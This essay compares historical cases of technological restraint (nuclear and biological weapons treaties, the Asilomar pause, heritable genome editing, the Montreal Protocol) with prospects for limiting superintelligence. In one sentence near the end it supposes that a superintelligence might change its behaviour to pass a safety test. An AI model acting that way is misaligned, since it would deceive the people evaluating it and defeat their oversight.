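The longest list of restrained technologies comes from Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance and law. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay on the project, includes many weapons. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust, even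 though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. In a later comment, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160 and said many still needed much more analysis.

### Why abandoned technologies are easy to miss

Maas thinks we underestimate how often people hold back from building a technology, because the technologies they abandon are less well known. Far more people have heard of the hydrogen bomb than of the nuclear-powered aircraft that American engineers worked on in the 1950s. An unbuilt weapon may leave only a few classified memos. Historians who find them may assume that the weapon would never have worked, even if officials rejected it because it was dangerous.

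Gaps in the historical record could make restraint look much rarer than it is. Suppose governments seriously consider 100 weapons, build 40 and abandon 60. If historians know about all 40 that were built but only 10 of those abandoned, they will conclude that governments abandon 10 of every 50 weapons they consider, or 20%, when the true figure is 60%.

Maas's later essay *No True Scotland* gives an older example of evidence that disappears. In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers that may have been 400 to 700 feet tall, higher than almost anything in Rome. Lightning burned them down, so we rarely think of them when we think of ancient engineering.

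But missing records can also make restraint look more successful than it was. If a government secretly breaks a treaty, historians will count the treaty as a success until someone exposes the breach. Maas was also looking for cases of restraint, so his list probably includes some that weren't. For instance, he suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. To find out how often people resist a tempting technology, we would need a list of all the tempting ones, including those they built, and nobody has one. His survey is enough to refute the claim that people never resist, but we can't use it to estimate the odds for superintelligence. Looking closely at a few cases is more useful for that.

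### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate, proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the system was in place.

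Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that countries ban the bomb first, discuss inspections afterwards, and keep the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union continued its own bomb project and abstained when the American plan came to a vote on 31 December, so the plan never restrained anyone.

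Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the Baruch Plan had so many problems that fixing one of them wouldn't have saved it. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world, and expected very different things from an agreement. But Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that an idea this radical became American policy within a year of Hiroshima, with some support from officials who normally cared mainly about national power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a warning from Boudreaux, another researcher, that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing would see an American offer to freeze AI at today's level as unfair for the same reason.

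The plan also relied on uranium being scarce. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more than experts had expected, so controlling the mines would no longer have worked. Plans to control AI through advanced chips similarly depend on those chips staying scarce, which China is trying to change.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required much less. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire any, and got access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty sets out the promises and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks them. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and leave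 cameras and seals at sites that governments declare.

Those checks missed Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Some countries also turned peaceful nuclear assistance into weapons programmes, and Summerscales counts India and Pakistan among them.

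President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2025 only nine did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, though his forecast may have been too gloomy. The treaty did little to limit the countries that already had nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpile grew from under 40,000 warheads in 1970 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

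### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. This goes much further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use in war but let countries own them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western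 governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The secret therefore survived for about 15 years, even though many people knew part of it and an accident killed dozens. This weakens the hope that whistleblowers would quickly expose a secret AI project. Members later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and put honest companies' secrets at risk. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same two objections.

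The Biological Weapons Convention still had some effect, because no government now openly claims to have such weapons. But the convention is much better evidence that governments will publicly disown a weapon than that they will give it up.

### Two pauses in genetics

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits.

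Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, which relied on a small profession where researchers knew one another and would lose their reputations by cheating. From 1976, American scientists with government grants also had to follow official guidelines or risk losing their funding. In 1977, a team in San Francisco that was trying to copy the gene for insulin used a piece of DNA the authorities hadn't yet certified, and then destroyed the results. Private companies could legally ignore the guidelines, though most said they would follow them.

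Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept research bans when they aren't sure they can contain a new danger. That is fair, but the full pause lasted only about seven months, and the biologists gave up very little by waiting. The pause also did not restrain the Soviet military, which was starting to use the same methods to improve its germ weapons.

The restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted longer. It covers changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting child could pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a prominent group of researchers called for a worldwide moratorium. No treaty followed, but more than 70 countries prohibit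 the practice, and China made it a specific crime in 2021.

Ethics committees, medical licences and journals do most of the checking. None of them stopped He Jiankui, and none of the several foreign scientists he told about his plans raised a public alarm. The world found out because a journalist discovered his trial documents and he then announced the births himself, so a more discreet doctor might have gone unnoticed. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on heritable editing, which suggests the restraint is weakening as the technique improves. Grace finds the case notable because so many countries held back without an agreement, although editing could in theory have made them more competitive.

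### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and useful chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve production, and soon agreed to phase it out completely. Rich countries had to stop by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with some exemptions. Every country has joined the agreement.

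Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they make, import and export, and they restrict trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Rich countries pay much of what it costs poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Scientists can check compliance independently by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the finding became public. Smuggling was a problem in the 1990s. Many of the substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree to limit those too.

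The phase-out of CFCs is the most successful of the five cases, and the easiest. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. The limits also didn't require people to give up refrigeration.

### Superintelligence beside the five cases

| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Substitute |
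|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low, but high for reactors | One in 1945, dozens of countries later | Good for large plants and tests | Partial: a strong ally |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Low, but high for the same biology | Dozens of countries | Poor | Nuclear weapons, for some |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unclear | High but distant | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Poor | Safer experiments |
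| Heritable genome editing | Low | Modest so far | Many clinics and laboratories | Poor | Embryo screening, for most couples |
| CFCs | Low | High | A few dozen producing countries | Good | Yes, within years |
| Superintelligence | Potentially decisive | Potentially enormous | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries | Good for huge training runs, poor for small research teams | Weaker AI, for some uses |

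Superintelligence most resembles nuclear weapons in military value, but the comparison makes restraint look too easy in one respect. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. A government with a thousand well-hidden warheads gives up little by agreeing not to build more. Nobody has found a similar point for AI, so a country in the lead might always gain something by going further.

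CFCs are the closest match to AI in commercial value, because companies were already making money from them and millions of customers liked the products, but the AI industry has far more to lose. Governments ran nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies are building AI and will lobby over any limit.

Of the past cases, nuclear technology in the late 1940s is closest to AI in the number of capable actors. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought it was easier to start developing AI than nuclear technology. That remains true of ordinary AI, but only a few companies can now train the most advanced models. If training keeps getting cheaper, the number of capable actors will be closer to that in biology.

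A giant data centre is about as hard to hide as a plant that makes bomb fuel. A small team looking for better training methods would be harder to detect, much like a biological weapons laboratory, because the same room can serve an innocent purpose. Nuclear weapons are also the closest precedent on substitutes, because weaker AI could provide many of the medical and economic benefits of a superintelligence but probably wouldn't reassure a government whose rival had one.

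Nuclear weapons are therefore the closest match on most of these features, and they are also the case where the most ambitious plan failed outright. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an international AI agency or monopoly would probably meet some of the same obstacles. It considers joint safety research more promising, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead argues that AI resembles a mixture of cases, because it threatens human lives, as nuclear and biological weapons do, while limiting it has an economic cost, as environmental rules do.

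The table doesn't show how people learned of each danger. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb did before Baruch spoke, and the ozone hole appeared in the data two years before Montreal. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so governments would have to restrain superintelligence based largely on arguments and forecasts. That is unusual, but the biologists of 1974 also paused before anyone had been hurt.

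### Slowing, limiting the spread and giving up

People often cite success at one kind of restraint as proof that a different kind would work. The biologists who met at Asilomar slowed research on recombinant DNA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits how many countries have nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol got the world to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is a poor precedent for a ban on superintelligence. An AI version of it would let the United States and China build superintelligence and stop everybody else. That might keep superintelligence away from terrorists, but it would not reduce the danger that the first one built kills everyone. AI Impacts makes a related point. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so rules that prevent most accidents provide most of the benefit. If a single AI system could endanger the whole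 world, a regime with the treaty's record, under which four more countries got nuclear weapons, would have failed four times.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they think great powers can keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, as they have done with bomb-making material and chemical weapons. But they consider mutual restraint between the great powers implausible, because armies want the abilities that make AI hazardous. The Baruch Plan would have required a rival to abandon the most powerful weapon in the world and submit to inspections permanently, which is much harder than agreeing to a six-month delay. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that even a short slowdown is impossible, as sceptics sometimes claim it does.

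Grace counts several things as slowing, including reducing effort across the whole field, moving effort from dangerous work to safer work, and halting one kind of work until people are confident it is safe. The last is a conditional prohibition, which has few precedents among treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including all three discussed here, and found none that named conditions under which the whole agreement would end. These treaties mostly set out how a single country can leave.

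Recombinant DNA is the best example of a conditional halt that ended as planned. Scientists stopped, agreed on precautions and started again. Part of the public also had some say. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976 and asked a panel of ordinary residents to study them. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. So at least one technology has come close to meeting both conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, scientific consensus and public support. It helped that biologists could test their fears on weakened bacteria, which wouldn't change their behavior to pass a test, whereas a superintelligence might.

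Permanent restraint is the hardest kind to prove, since people can always change their minds. The writer Kevin Kelly has claimed that no kind of technology has ever completely died out. Maas's *Technically Lost* finds some real losses, but many "lost" inventions turn out to survive somewhere or to have been rediscovered. The ability to make something can fade faster than the knowledge that it works. The United States forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material for its warheads, after production stopped in the late 1980s, and had to work it out again in the 2000s. But an AI model is a file, and anyone who kept a copy could run it again the same day. A ban on superintelligence would therefore benefit less from forgetting than a ban on a complicated physical product would.

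### Did restraint work only where it was cheap?

A sceptic can accept all of these cases and still expect restraint to fail for superintelligence. CFCs had substitutes. Most couples who might want to edit an embryo to avoid passing on a disease can screen embryos instead. The Asilomar pause delayed biologists by a few months. America gave up germ weapons when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union, which thought germ weapons were worth having, cheated. In 1946, when nuclear weapons looked decisive, neither great power would take a risk to stop them. On this reading, people hold back when they lose little by it, and forgoing superintelligence would mean giving up more than anyone ever has.

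The best evidence that countries can give up a technology they consider useful comes from nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan each had a dangerous neighbour and a secret weapons programme, and both ended their programmes. An informant inside Taiwan's programme helped to expose it in the 1980s. Sweden abandoned its plans in the 1960s, although it had no formal ally to protect it. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

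A sceptic would be largely right to say that American protection was South Korea's substitute for nuclear weapons, and that Washington threatened to withdraw it. That means governments can create a substitute where the technology doesn't offer one. America could, for example, promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with countries that don't build their own. But no stronger power can protect or threaten the United States and China. The nuclear record gives good reason to think that the two leading countries could stop others, but much less reason to think they would stop themselves.

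The case of biological weapons only partly supports the reply. It shows that a great power can close a large weapons programme before any treaty requires it to, as America did in 1969. But American officials had selfish reasons to stop, because they had come to see germ weapons as unreliable and feared that poorer countries would copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, also failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing germ weapons, and a superintelligence treaty without inspections would probably restrain a determined government no better.

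The two superpowers eventually gave up weapons they valued. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had scrapped 2,692, with each other's inspectors watching. The treaty lasted until 2019, when America withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Both sides had also kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. But the Soviet Union, which had refused foreign inspectors in 1946, did let them into its missile bases. That change took 41 years, several crises and a new kind of Soviet leader. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that governments would have much less time to reach the same point with AI.
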